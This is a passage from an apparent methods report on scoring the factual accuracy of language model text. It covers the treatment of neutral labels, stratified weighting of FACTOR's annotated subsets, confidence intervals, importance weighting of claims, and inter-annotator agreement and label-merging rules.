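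*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* has the scoring closest to FACTOR's labels. A language model checks a long answer against each expected point. A point scores 1 if the answer includes it, 0.5 if it is partly right, 0 if it is missing and −2 if the answer contradicts it. Contradictions also count double in the denominator. If no points are partly right, the score for each group of equally important points is (T − 2F) / (T + N + 2F). The paper's stated reason for penalising contradictions is that a cautious answer would otherwise score the same as a confidently wrong one. The invented models at the start of this section would score 14% (cautious), 8% (moderate) and −14% (talkative).

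Benchmarks also differ on when a model should abstain. *Composition Collapse* (2026) accepts an abstention if the answer is impossible to know, as with invented people or places, but marks it incorrect for real facts from before the model's training cutoff. *HalluScore* (2026) counts both "I don't know" and a wrong answer that the model presents as uncertain as errors, but not as hallucinations. *Know2Guess* (2026) reports abstentions separately for questions where the model should abstain and questions where it should answer. The separate rates show that the model Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered.

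### Choosing a rule

Counting neutral items as not true is the natural way to measure a model's knowledge when the model has been asked for the fact, because a non-answer to a direct question doesn't show knowledge, even if it is honest. The rule suits free continuations less well. A model that writes about Donne's retirement instead of his next post may still have learned that he became Chief Justice, so the score is better read as a minimum estimate of the model's knowledge.

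The share of all output that is false, F / (T + F + N), is more useful for measuring how often a model misleads people. It treats neutral items as acceptable. This is appropriate where a mistake does serious harm and a missing answer does little, for example if a reader can easily look the fact up elsewhere. It should never be the only score, because a model that made no factual claims would get a perfect result.

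Factual accuracy, with neutral items left out, seems the best main score when continuations aren't steered towards the fact, because it doesn't penalise a change of subject. But a model that tends to drift away from facts it doesn't know will score higher than if it had addressed every fact. This makes it hard to compare two models with the same accuracy but very different neutral rates.

A penalty is useful when researchers can say roughly how much worse a false statement is than no statement. A penalty of 9 might be reasonable in medicine, but the right penalty for a pub quiz is probably zero. No penalty is obviously right for a general comparison of models, and any choice will favour some models over others.

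Researchers should publish the counts of true, false and neutral labels with whichever score they use, so that readers who disagree with its treatment of neutral output can apply their own rule. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside FActScore, and Amatya and colleagues also ask for claim counts and abstention rates.

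## Weighting annotated subsets into one score

When labelled items come from groups of unequal size, the overall score depends on how the groups are weighted as well as on how neutral items are counted. In the FACTOR study, Muhlgay and colleagues sampled equally from each model's right and wrong subsets, although the right subset was about four times as large.

Equal samples make it possible to test whether a model that prefers the false version of a sentence also tends to write falsehoods about that fact. A random draw of 200 examples would have included only about 40 from the wrong subset, and few of their continuations would have addressed the fact. But equal samples also make the overall average too low, because each model's wrong subset makes up half of the sample and only about a fifth of the benchmark.

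### The stratified estimate

Weighting each subset by how common it is corrects this. Statisticians call such subsets strata. To estimate the average of a whole population, they take the average of the labelled items in each stratum and weight it by that stratum's share of the population:

estimate = Σ (Nₕ / N) × ȳₕ,

where Nₕ is the number of items in stratum h, N is the total number of items, and ȳₕ is the average among the labelled items in stratum h.

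Suppose a benchmark has 800 easy facts and 200 hard ones. Annotators check 100 of each and find that a model is right on 60% of the easy facts and 10% of the hard ones. The plain average of the 200 labels is 35%, but the stratified estimate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* that each stratum is weighted by its size in the population, regardless of how many labels it received. If the items to label are drawn at random within each stratum, the estimate is correct on average.

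### FACTOR's labels and weights

These are the published label shares. The rows marked "weighted" combine the two subsets in proportion to their shares of all the true–false sentence pairs in the Wikipedia benchmark.

| Model | Subset | Neutral | True | False | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Right | 62.4% | 11.3% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J 6B | Wrong | 48.8% | 5.4% | 45.8% | 10.5% |
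| GPT-J 6B | All (weighted) | 59.5% | 10.0% | 30.5% | 24.8% |
| OPT-66B | Right | 54.1% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 46.6% |
| OPT-66B | Wrong | 55.1% | 2.1% | 42.8% | 4.6% |
| OPT-66B | All (weighted) | 54.3% | 17.7% | 28.4% | 38.8% |

Readers can recover the weights from the table. If w is the right subset's share of the pairs, GPT-J's neutral rates give 62.4w + 48.8(1 − w) = 59.5, so w is about 0.787. For OPT-66B, the true rates give a w of about 0.81. Each model therefore preferred the true sentence in about four out of five pairs.

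The weights are so similar that they explain almost none of the gap between the models. Giving GPT-J the weight of OPT-66B would raise its score by only half a point. The gap comes from the labels within the right subset. GPT-J was more accurate than OPT-66B in the wrong subset.

OPT-66B's published weighted false rate of 28.4% is probably a misprint for 28.0%. The weighted row adds up to 100.4%, which is more than rounding can explain. A weight of 0.81 gives a false rate of 28.0%, which brings the total to 100%. The published accuracy of 38.8% also fits 28.0% better, since a false rate of 28.4% would give 38.4%. The calculations below use 28.0%.

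The table gives percentages, but the number of labels can be estimated from them. Discarding 14.5% of 1,200 continuations leaves 1,026, or about 256 per group. The whole numbers below add up to 1,026 and reproduce every percentage in the four subset rows. They are this report's reconstruction, and another combination might also fit.

| Group | Neutral | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
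| GPT-J, right | 166 | 30 | 70 | 266 |
| GPT-J, wrong | 127 | 14 | 119 | 260 |
| OPT-66B, right | 139 | 55 | 63 | 257 |
| OPT-66B, wrong | 134 | 5 | 104 | 243 |

Without weighting, GPT-J would score 18.9% (44 true out of 233 relevant continuations) and OPT-66B would score 26.4% (60 out of 227). Weighting raises both scores and widens the gap from 7.5 to 14 percentage points.

### Weighting the accuracies or the totals

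There are two ways to weight factual accuracy, and they give different answers. The first is to average the two accuracies. For GPT-J, this gives

0.787 × 30.0% + 0.213 × 10.5% = 25.8%.

The second is to weight the true and false rates first and then divide:

10.0 / (10.0 + 30.5) = 24.7%.

The published figure is 24.8%, so Muhlgay and colleagues evidently used the second method, with the small difference due to rounding. Their caption calls the row a weighted average of the two subsets, which a reader could easily take to mean the first method.

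The two methods give GPT-J different scores because it wrote neutral continuations less often in the wrong subset (48.8%) than in the right one (62.4%). The wrong subset contains 21% of the pairs but would supply about 27% of the continuations that address the fact. The second method weights it at 27%, which lowers the score. OPT-66B was neutral about equally often in both subsets, so the first method would give it 38.6%, almost the same as the published 38.8%.

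The one-point difference here matters little, but the two methods could differ by much more. Suppose a model's continuations in the right subset are neutral 90% of the time and true in 90% of the remaining cases, while in the wrong subset they are neutral 10% of the time and true in 10% of the remaining cases. If the right subset has a weight of 0.8, averaging the accuracies gives 74%, and dividing the weighted totals gives 35%.

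Dividing the totals seems better because it estimates what share of the model's relevant statements would be true if it continued every opening in the benchmark. This is the same as factual accuracy on a benchmark without subsets. Averaging the accuracies gives a subset its full weight even if the model rarely addresses the facts in it.

### What the accuracy gap hides

OPT-66B's accuracy is higher than GPT-J's (38.8% versus 24.8%) mainly because it writes more true continuations. Based on the weighted label rates, in 1,000 continuations GPT-J would write 100 true ones and OPT-66B 177. GPT-J would write about 305 that contradict the target fact, and OPT-66B about 280. OPT-66B would also write about 52 fewer neutral ones.

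So OPT-66B was much more likely to state the fact correctly but only slightly less likely to state something false. Someone who wanted to avoid being misled would have had little reason to choose it over the smaller model. Factual accuracy doesn't show this, because it rises in the same way whether a model makes more true statements or fewer false ones.

Even in their right subsets, both models also produced more false continuations than true ones, and 70% of GPT-J's relevant continuations there were false. This can happen because an example falls in the right subset if the model gives the true sentence a higher likelihood than one particular alternative. A model might give 1985 a higher likelihood than 1987 and still generate one of many other years when it writes freely.

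More than half of the labels were neutral. If each model had been made to address the target fact in every continuation, those neutral continuations would have become true or false. If all of them became false, GPT-J would be right 10.0% of the time and OPT-66B 17.7%. If all of them became true, GPT-J would be right 69.5% of the time and OPT-66B 72.0%. These ranges mostly overlap, so the labels alone don't establish which model would be right more often if both always had to answer.

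The extremes are unlikely, though. If the two models were equally accurate on the facts they skipped, OPT-66B would stay ahead whatever that accuracy was. If OPT-66B kept its accuracy of 38.8% on its skipped facts, GPT-J would need about 48% on its own to catch up, roughly twice its accuracy on the facts it addressed. A model might avoid some facts it knows, but it is hard to see why GPT-J would do this much more often than OPT-66B.

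### How certain the ranking is

The published scores come without error bars, so those below are calculated here from the reconstructed counts. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with a new sample. For a share p based on n independent items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

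The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

The weighted score needs a longer formula because it divides one estimate by another. Let R be the score and S the weighted share of continuations that aren't neutral. Give each true continuation the value 1 − R, each false one −R and each neutral one 0. If vₕ is the variance of these values in subset h, wₕ is the subset's weight and nₕ is the number of labels in it, then

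standard error ≈ (1/S) × √(Σ wₕ² vₕ / nₕ).

The standard error is 3.4 percentage points for GPT-J and 3.8 for OPT-66B. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the two squares, or 5.1 points, so the 14-point gap has a confidence interval of about 4 to 24 points.

That interval is too narrow because the three continuations of each opening aren't independent. With three continuations per example and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + 2ρ. The correlation in the FACTOR data is unknown, but the table gives the result for three possible values.

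| Correlation between continuations of one example | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5.1 points | 4 to 24 points |
| 1/3 | 6.6 points | 1 to 27 points |
| 1 (always the same label) | 8.9 points | −3 to 31 points |

The middle value comes from an example of Miller's, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Under that assumption, 300 continuations of 100 openings give about the same precision as 180 continuations of different openings. The interval for OPT-66B's lead would then only just exclude zero, and it would include zero once the correlation reached about 0.47. The filtering left some examples with fewer than three continuations, so these intervals may be slightly too wide.

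Researchers who have the individual labels can estimate the correlation instead of guessing it. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how much scores in the same group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent. An error that large can make a ranking that looked clear uncertain.

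Small counts also make the subset accuracies uncertain. OPT-66B's accuracy of 4.6% in the wrong subset is based on just five true continuations. The usual formula gives an interval of 0.7% to 8.5%, while the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples, runs from 2.0% to 10.3%. GPT-J's Wilson interval for the same subset is 6.4% to 16.9%. The two Wilson intervals overlap, so GPT-J's apparent advantage on these facts could be chance. None of these intervals accounts for the repeated openings.

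Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 independent questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The clustered version was also unreliable in small samples. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for independent questions and, for grouped questions, a Bayesian model that includes the grouping. Since the FACTOR study had at most 100 examples per group, the intervals in the table above may also be somewhat too narrow.

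Using the same examples for both models would have made the comparison more precise. Some facts are hard for every model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each fact removes part of that shared difficulty. In Miller's formula, the variance of the gap falls by twice the product of the two standard errors and the correlation between the scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the FACTOR gap would be about 30% smaller.

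### What the ranking says about FACTOR accuracy

Muhlgay and colleagues conclude that when perplexity and FACTOR accuracy disagree, FACTOR accuracy better reflects how truthfully a model writes. Their evidence is a single pair of models, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the more accurate one. Choosing the larger model would also have worked, since OPT-66B has 11 times as many parameters as GPT-J.

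The comparison between subsets is better evidence. GPT-J was right in 30.0% of its relevant continuations when it had preferred the true sentence and 10.5% when it had preferred the false one. For OPT-66B, the figures were 46.6% and 4.6%. Even if the three continuations of each example are counted as one, both differences are larger than chance would readily explain, though GPT-J's only just. A model's preference between two versions of a sentence therefore helps predict whether what it writes will be accurate. The comparison does not show whether FACTOR accuracy ranks models better than perplexity does. Testing that would require labels for many more pairs.

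### How to divide the labels between subsets

Equal sampling made it possible to compare the subsets, but it was an inefficient way to estimate the overall scores. The wrong subsets received about half of the labels but account for less than 5% of the variance in either score, because their weights are so small. Dividing the same number of labels in proportion to subset size would have lowered the variance by about 30%, based on the same reconstructed counts.

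The best possible division gives more labels to strata that are large or have more varied outcomes. For these data, it would put 82% of GPT-J's labels and 87% of OPT-66B's in the right subset, but would reduce the variance by only another 1% to 2%. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) similarly found in two applications that the best division was only modestly better than a proportional one, even when it was calculated from the true variation in each stratum, which nobody would know before labelling. The paper recommends the proportional division as the default.

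Liu and colleagues give much the same advice for evaluations that divide a model's responses into bands by an automatic judge's score and have people label a sample from each band. Labelling more responses from some bands than from others sometimes reduced the error considerably, but it increased the error when the judge was confident about responses on which the human labels varied, because those bands then received too few labels. Their ranking experiments also showed that a method that estimates each system's score more accurately doesn't necessarily pick the best system more often, which is a caution for studies like FACTOR.

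A new study could avoid the conflict between the two aims by dividing most labels proportionally and setting a minimum for the wrong subset. The minimum should depend on the expected number of true and false labels, since neutral ones don't count towards either subset's accuracy. With OPT-66B, 240 continuations from the wrong subset produced only about five true ones.

### Weighting claims by importance

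The weights described so far correct for how the researchers drew their sample, and anyone with the benchmark can check them. Weights can also reflect how much each claim matters to the reader. These are most useful when annotators check every claim in a response, because without them a single wrong answer among many correct details may barely lower the score.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, give the example of a question about how many planets the solar system has. A response that answers "nine" and adds a paragraph of accurate facts about the planets still gets a high precision score. To measure the problem, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write paragraph-length answers to 6,733 questions. The model then wrote two altered versions of each answer, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that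 made it false.

GPT-4o also ranked the claims in each response by importance to the question and labelled each one vital, okay or less important. *Vital precision* is the share of vital claims that the sources support. *Vital recall* uses a list, drawn from source documents, of points that a good answer should contain. It is the share of the vital points on that list that the response covers. Two stricter measures flag individual responses, one if any vital claim is unsupported and the other if any vital point is missing.

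The table gives the averages for questions with a single right answer. In the last two rows, a higher figure means more flagged responses.

| Measure | Unaltered | Key fact removed | Key fact made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (all claims equal) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of all points | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
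| Responses with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Responses missing a vital point | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Making the key fact false lowered FActScore by 6 points and vital precision by 24. Removing the fact lowered vital recall by 25 points but hardly changed the other two scores, because precision covers only the claims a text makes.

The strict measures catch most falsified answers but also flag nearly half of the unaltered ones. Some of those flags may be correct, since GPT-4o also makes unprompted mistakes. Still, a flag on its own is weak evidence that something important is wrong. The test may also favour the new measures, because the same model chose which fact to alter and later judged which claims were vital. People might have disagreed with both choices.

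Importance weighting worked less well for open-ended requests such as "Tell me about George Washington". Making the key fact false lowered FActScore by 5 points and vital precision by 7. GPT-4o had labelled about 11 of 29 claims as vital in these responses, compared with 4 of 22 for single-answer questions, so one error again had little effect on the score. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace. Importance is even harder to judge in a free continuation, because there is no request to measure it against.

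Vital precision ignores everything that isn't vital. A graded score keeps all the claims and gives each one a weight:

weighted precision = Σ vᵢsᵢ / Σ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the importance of claim i, and sᵢ is 1 if the source supports it and 0 otherwise. Take an invented response with ten claims, ranked by importance, of which only the first is wrong. Equal weights give 90%. Weights that fall steadily from 10 for the first claim to 1 for the last give 82%. If only the first two claims are vital, vital precision is 50%.

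All three figures describe the same response, so the choice of weights needs a justification. Wanner and colleagues tested steadily falling weights but left them out of their main measures, because using them means assuming that every claim is strictly more important than the next. They don't settle where better weights should come from, and suggest that the answer may depend on users' preferences and the type of question. One option they describe would at least base the weights on recorded human judgements. It comes from a 2006 study of question-answering systems, which combined the ratings of several assessors. A fact that four out of five assessors call vital could then count for more than one that only two call vital.

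People can label importance consistently when there is a clear question. For the Japanese benchmark in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, two more annotators relabelled 50 claims. Each annotator's importance labels matched the originals on 96% of the claims, compared with 94% for factuality. However, the benchmark's three categories (direct answers, supporting claims and irrelevant claims) don't determine how many supporting details a wrong answer should outweigh.

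The same benchmark shows how the weights can change a ranking. Six models acted as fact-checkers, each reading a claim and the page that annotators had used as evidence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, while the next three models each scored 74.1%. It was right on 77.0% of the supporting claims but only 67.0% of the direct answers, the lowest of the four in that category. There were about two and a half times as many supporting claims as direct answers, so they had more weight in the overall score. If the two categories counted equally, Claude Sonnet 5 would fall from first to fourth, although less than a percentage point would separate the four models.

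If the target facts are fixed, researchers could have people rate each fact's importance when it is selected, before the model writes anything. They could then multiply the fact's true and false labels by that rating before adding them up. Rating the facts first would keep annotators from calling a fact unimportant because a model got it wrong. The importance ratings would have to stay separate from the weights for the right and wrong subsets. Researchers should also publish the score without the importance ratings, so that readers can see how much of a model's lead depends on judgments of importance.

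## How far annotators agree, and where they part

Muhlgay and colleagues report neither how many people labelled the FACTOR continuations nor how often they agreed. A small difference in how annotators label can change the score a lot. GPT-J's right subset has about 166 neutral, 30 true and 70 false labels, so its factual accuracy, which leaves out neutral labels, is 30%. If a second annotator accepted partial statements of the target fact and labelled 17 of the neutral continuations true, accuracy would rise to 40%, even though the two annotators agreed on 94% of the continuations.

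### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It tends to be high when one label is very common, because two people who nearly always choose that label will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find pₑ, multiply the shares of items to which the two annotators gave a particular label, do the same for every other label, and add up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

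The table shows invented labels for 100 continuations.

| | B: neutral | B: true | B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: neutral | 84 | 3 | 2 | 89 |
| A: true | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A: false | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 89 | 6 | 5 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 84 + 3 + 3 = 90 continuations, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.89² + 0.06² + 0.05², or about 0.80, so kappa is only about 0.50. If all three labels had been equally common, the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.85.

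The lower figure indicates a problem because factual accuracy leaves out neutral items, so it depends entirely on the continuations that at least one annotator labelled true or false. There were 16 of these, and the two annotators agreed on only six.

Of two recent studies, the one with higher raw agreement had the lower kappa. Annotators working for Qiu and colleagues agreed on 94.4% of 250 items, with a kappa of 0.73. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether quotations back up clinical claims, two annotators agreed on 91.4% of 70 items, with a kappa of 0.85. Both of Qiu's annotators chose "not enough information" for 215 of the 250 items, so they would often have matched by chance. The clinical sample was more balanced because the researchers chose 30 claims that a language model had judged fully supported, 30 partly supported and 10 neither.

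A balanced sample makes kappa more informative about the rarer labels, but the result doesn't describe agreement on claims as they normally occur. Amatya and colleagues warn of this limitation about their own balanced check.

Kappa also doesn't show the direction of disagreements. In the GPT-J example above, it would be 0.89, which many researchers would call almost perfect, even though one annotator's labels give a score ten points higher than the other's. A full table of both annotators' labels, like the one above, would show the difference.

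### What happened when MUCH dropped the neutral label

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that estimate how certain a model is about each of its claims. Four small models answered about 800 factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German. Every question came with a Wikipedia page that contained the answer. A rule-based program split the 6,448 answers into 34,145 claims, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, labelled each claim using extracts from the page.

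Dentan and colleagues at first included a neutral label for information that was ambiguous or irrelevant to the question. The models rarely used it, but the researchers found that it caused most of the disagreements between annotators. They give no figures for this, and "annotators" could refer to the two models as well as to people. The researchers dropped the label and had every claim relabelled as correct or incorrect. They then discarded any answer containing a claim on which the two models disagreed.

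| Who labelled | Claims | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, before filtering | 34,145 | 0.753 |
| Two people, before filtering | 511 | 0.797 |
| Two people, after filtering | 865 | 0.922 |
| Each person against the models' shared label, after filtering | 865 | 0.821 and 0.848 |

The two people agreed more on the answers left after filtering, which suggests that the models and the people found many of the same answers difficult. Removing difficult answers makes sense for this benchmark, since a test of confidence estimates needs claims whose correctness is clear. The rise in agreement from 0.797 to 0.922 comes from the filtering and perhaps partly from the different samples. It doesn't show the effect of dropping the neutral label, because the people used only two labels both times.

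The cases that the neutral label had covered still arose. The MUCH guidelines required annotators to mark unverifiable claims as incorrect and a model's statement that it cannot answer as correct. Details added to a wrong answer also counted as incorrect, whereas under FActScore they would be irrelevant. An "incorrect" label in MUCH can therefore mean that a claim is false or unverifiable. The remaining disagreements often arose when the Wikipedia page lacked the information needed to check a claim, which is when an annotator would want a neutral label.

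Filtering removed 24% of the answers but 39% of the claims, because the discarded answers averaged 8.5 claims, compared with 4.3 in the answers that remained. One disputed claim was enough to remove an answer, so longer answers were more likely to be removed even if their individual claims were no harder. If the models had a 5% chance of disagreeing on each claim, independent of the others, an answer with four claims would be kept 81% of the time and one with eight claims 66%.

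For a study of how accurately models write, this approach would mostly hide the problem, because it would remove many of the longer texts and score only the easier ones that remain. The agreement between people and models, at 0.82 to 0.85, also does not cover the discarded claims. Keeping the neutral label and reporting the score with and without disputed items would be more informative.

### Agreement on three labels

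FActScore and a later variant, D-FActScore, both use the labels supported, not supported and irrelevant. Two people labelled about a tenth of the data for each. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) introduced D-FActScore to catch biographies that mix up people with the same name. One model's biography of Dick Hanley combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of an American football figure, both named Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports each date for one of the two men, so the biography got a perfect FActScore.

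Chiang and Lee's annotators first decided how many people a paragraph seemed to describe. They then matched each person to a Wikipedia page and checked the facts about that person against that page alone.

| Study | Model that wrote the text | Raw agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | InstructGPT | 96% | 0.9 |
| FActScore | ChatGPT | 90% | 0.8 |
| FActScore | PerplexityAI | 88% | 0.7 |
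| D-FActScore | Tulu 2 13B | 85.3% | 0.5 |
| D-FActScore | ChatGPT | 84.2% | About 0 |
| D-FActScore | Llama 2 13B | 74.4% | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Neither study reports kappa, so the last column gives estimates, which assume that both annotators used each label as often as it occurs in the study's overall results. The estimates are rough, particularly for D-FActScore, where the double-labelled sample was only ten paragraphs per model, with about 21 facts per paragraph.

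The estimate for ChatGPT in the D-FActScore study is probably much too low. Overall, only 7.9% of ChatGPT's facts did not count as supported. If that share also held in the ten paragraphs, annotators who disagreed on 15.8% of the facts could not have agreed that any fact was unsupported. Those paragraphs probably contained more errors than average.

Even so, D-FActScore labels seem harder to agree on. A different decision about whom a paragraph describes can change the labels of many facts at once. The annotators agreed on the number of people in at least nine of each model's ten paragraphs, but Chiang and Lee don't report how often the annotators chose the same Wikipedia page. Agreement on the facts was lowest for Llama, whose paragraphs usually read like one biography but contained facts about an average of 1.7 people. Different decisions about whom the paragraphs describe could explain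 this, but ten paragraphs are too few to confirm it.

These figures also don't measure disagreement about what the facts are, because in both studies the two annotators labelled the same list of facts. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) had two people independently split three German administrative documents into facts. Agreement varied widely despite several rounds of work on detailed guidelines, and the main difficulty was deciding how finely to split the text. A fixed target fact avoids this problem during labelling, but two people might still have worded it differently.

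### Disagreements that involve neutral

Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, turned search engine questions into claims, for example that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. Annotators read sections of Wikipedia articles and decided whether each one supported a claim, refuted it or did neither. Two annotators read every section, and three more read any section in which at least one of the first two had found evidence.

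| Conflicting labels | Sections |
|---|---|
| Supported and neutral | 20,366 |
| Refuted and neutral | 10,778 |
| Supported and refuted | 6,248 |

Of these conflicts, 83% involved the neutral label, though a section that received all three labels may count more than once. Agreement among all annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a similar statistic for more than two people), was only 0.36. It was 0.52 for article introductions, where relevant information is easier to find.

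When one annotator labels a claim neutral and another does not, sometimes one has found evidence that the other missed. In other cases, they disagree about how directly a text must address a claim. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) notes that evidence that refutes a claim can be hard to distinguish from irrelevant evidence, and tells annotators to choose "refute" only if the evidence clearly shows the opposite of the claim.

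People can also agree that an item is neutral without agreeing on why. Qiu's two annotators both labelled 215 items "not enough information", but they chose the same detailed reason for only 54.9% of them (kappa 0.36). When the researchers combined the reasons into two groups, hard and not hard, agreement rose to 93.0% and kappa to 0.71. Subdividing the neutral label is therefore useful only if the categories are broad enough for people to apply consistently.

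### Merging several labels into one

When several people label the same item, researchers usually need one final label. A majority vote picks the most common one. This is simple and transparent, but with three annotators it fails if all three choose different labels or if two make the same mistake.

Annotators can instead discuss the items they disagree on, as Qiu's annotators did for 14 of their 250 items. In discussion, one annotator can point out a passage the other missed, but the more confident annotator may also prevail. Researchers should calculate agreement from the labels given before discussion, since everyone agrees afterwards.

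A new person can also settle disagreements between annotators. In *Peerify* (2026), two language models labelled claims from peer reviews, and a person settled their disagreements without knowing which model had given which label. The person sided with one model about 49% of the time and the other about 41%, and rejected both labels about 10% of the time. An arbiter should therefore be free to choose a label that neither annotator gave.

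Thorne and colleagues used MACE, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. This helps if some annotators are careless. But if most share a questionable reading of the guidelines, MACE can rate a careful dissenter as unreliable.

JSFactCheckBench, the Japanese benchmark from *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, gives priority to judgements backed by evidence. If any annotator chooses "supported" or "refuted", that label overrides "NotEnoughInfo". A majority vote applies only when "supported" and "refuted" conflict. "Unevaluable", the label for statements that nobody could verify in principle, applies only if all three annotators choose it. Otherwise, votes for it are ignored.

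| Labels from three annotators | Majority vote | JSFactCheckBench's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, supported, NotEnoughInfo | Supported | Supported |
| Supported, NotEnoughInfo, NotEnoughInfo | NotEnoughInfo | Supported |
| Refuted, NotEnoughInfo, NotEnoughInfo | NotEnoughInfo | Refuted |
| Supported, Unevaluable, Unevaluable | Unevaluable | Supported |
| Supported, refuted, NotEnoughInfo | No majority | Two further annotators discuss it |
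| NotEnoughInfo from all three | NotEnoughInfo | NotEnoughInfo |

In three of these six cases, one annotator's judgement turns a neutral result into a verdict. This is sensible if annotators mainly err by overlooking evidence. Suppose the pages settle a claim, but each annotator independently has a 30% chance of missing the relevant passage. A majority vote then gives NotEnoughInfo 22% of the time, compared with less than 3% under the evidence rule.

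The evidence rule works less well if annotators tend to read too much into a passage. If the pages don't settle a claim, but each of three annotators has a 5% chance of thinking they do, at least one will make this mistake 14% of the time. Under the evidence rule, one such mistake can be enough to give the claim an unjustified verdict. Under a majority vote, the risk is below 1%. The size of the neutral class therefore depends partly on how researchers merge the labels, so neutral rates from studies with different rules aren't directly comparable.

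The rule settled 98% of the factuality labels in JSFactCheckBench automatically. It also settles claims with one vote for "supported" and two for NotEnoughInfo, so 98% is not an agreement rate. The paper doesn't report how often the three original annotators agreed. In the later check of 50 claims, agreement was 94%. The new annotators received the passage behind the original judgement, so they could catch a misreading of it, but they did not repeat the search for evidence.

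A similar rule could work for continuations. An annotator who chooses true or false would mark the words that state or contradict the target fact, and a second person would check those words before the label replaces a neutral one. This would catch statements that other annotators missed without letting one person's misreading decide the label.

### Error or legitimate variation

All these rules assume that each item should end up with one label. That is reasonable if disagreement comes from mistakes. If annotators choose between two labels and each is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But if people interpret the text differently, adding annotators only shows more precisely how opinion is divided.

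Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement was only noise. They took 500 sentence pairs from five datasets and asked 50 people per pair how likely the second sentence was, given the first. Raters answered on a slider from "definitely false" to "definitely true." Removing unreliable raters left an average of 39 ratings per pair.

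If the differences were noise around one correct answer, the ratings should form a single cluster. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether a model with one cluster or a model that could have several better predicted ratings they had held back. For 20% of the pairs, a second cluster had more than a fifth of the weight. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single cluster, so the study supports one correct label in most cases.

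Annotators disagreed more when they saw more context. In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when they also saw a full paragraph. Longer texts demand more concentration, which could explain some of the increase, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part exploratory. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a longer prefix would be enough to make annotators agree.

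*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that researchers should not try to remove variation that comes from real ambiguity or subjectivity. It reserves the word "error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or a misunderstanding of the instructions. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared model responses, which found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. However, people can reasonably differ in which response they prefer, and taste matters much less when they judge a factual claim, such as whether Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru.

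*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a task on which people disagreed although only one label was typically correct. The paper attributes this to annotators finding it hard to imagine a different scenario. Annotators, even a majority of them, could likewise mislabel the continuation about Samoa as false because they don't think of Donne holding both posts.

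*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that observed label variation is all useful or all noise. One way to examine the variation is to ask annotators for their reasons. *EVADE* (2025) describes the dataset VariErr NLI, in which annotators explained their labels and a second round of judging checked whether each explanation supported its label. A label with a valid explanation counts as legitimate variation, even if another annotator chose differently. *In the Eye of the Beholder* points out that the explanations in an older dataset, e-SNLI, came from people who had not assigned the labels, so those explanations can't show why the original annotators disagreed.

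For factual labels, the most direct evidence comes from Min and colleagues, who sorted the disagreements between FActScore's annotators by cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different interpretations of the information | 21% |
| Subjective statement | 21% |
| Annotator's mistake | 21% |
| Fact implied but not stated | 16% |
| How strictly to judge | 11% |
| Wikipedia inconsistent | 5% |
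| Two people with similar names | 5% |

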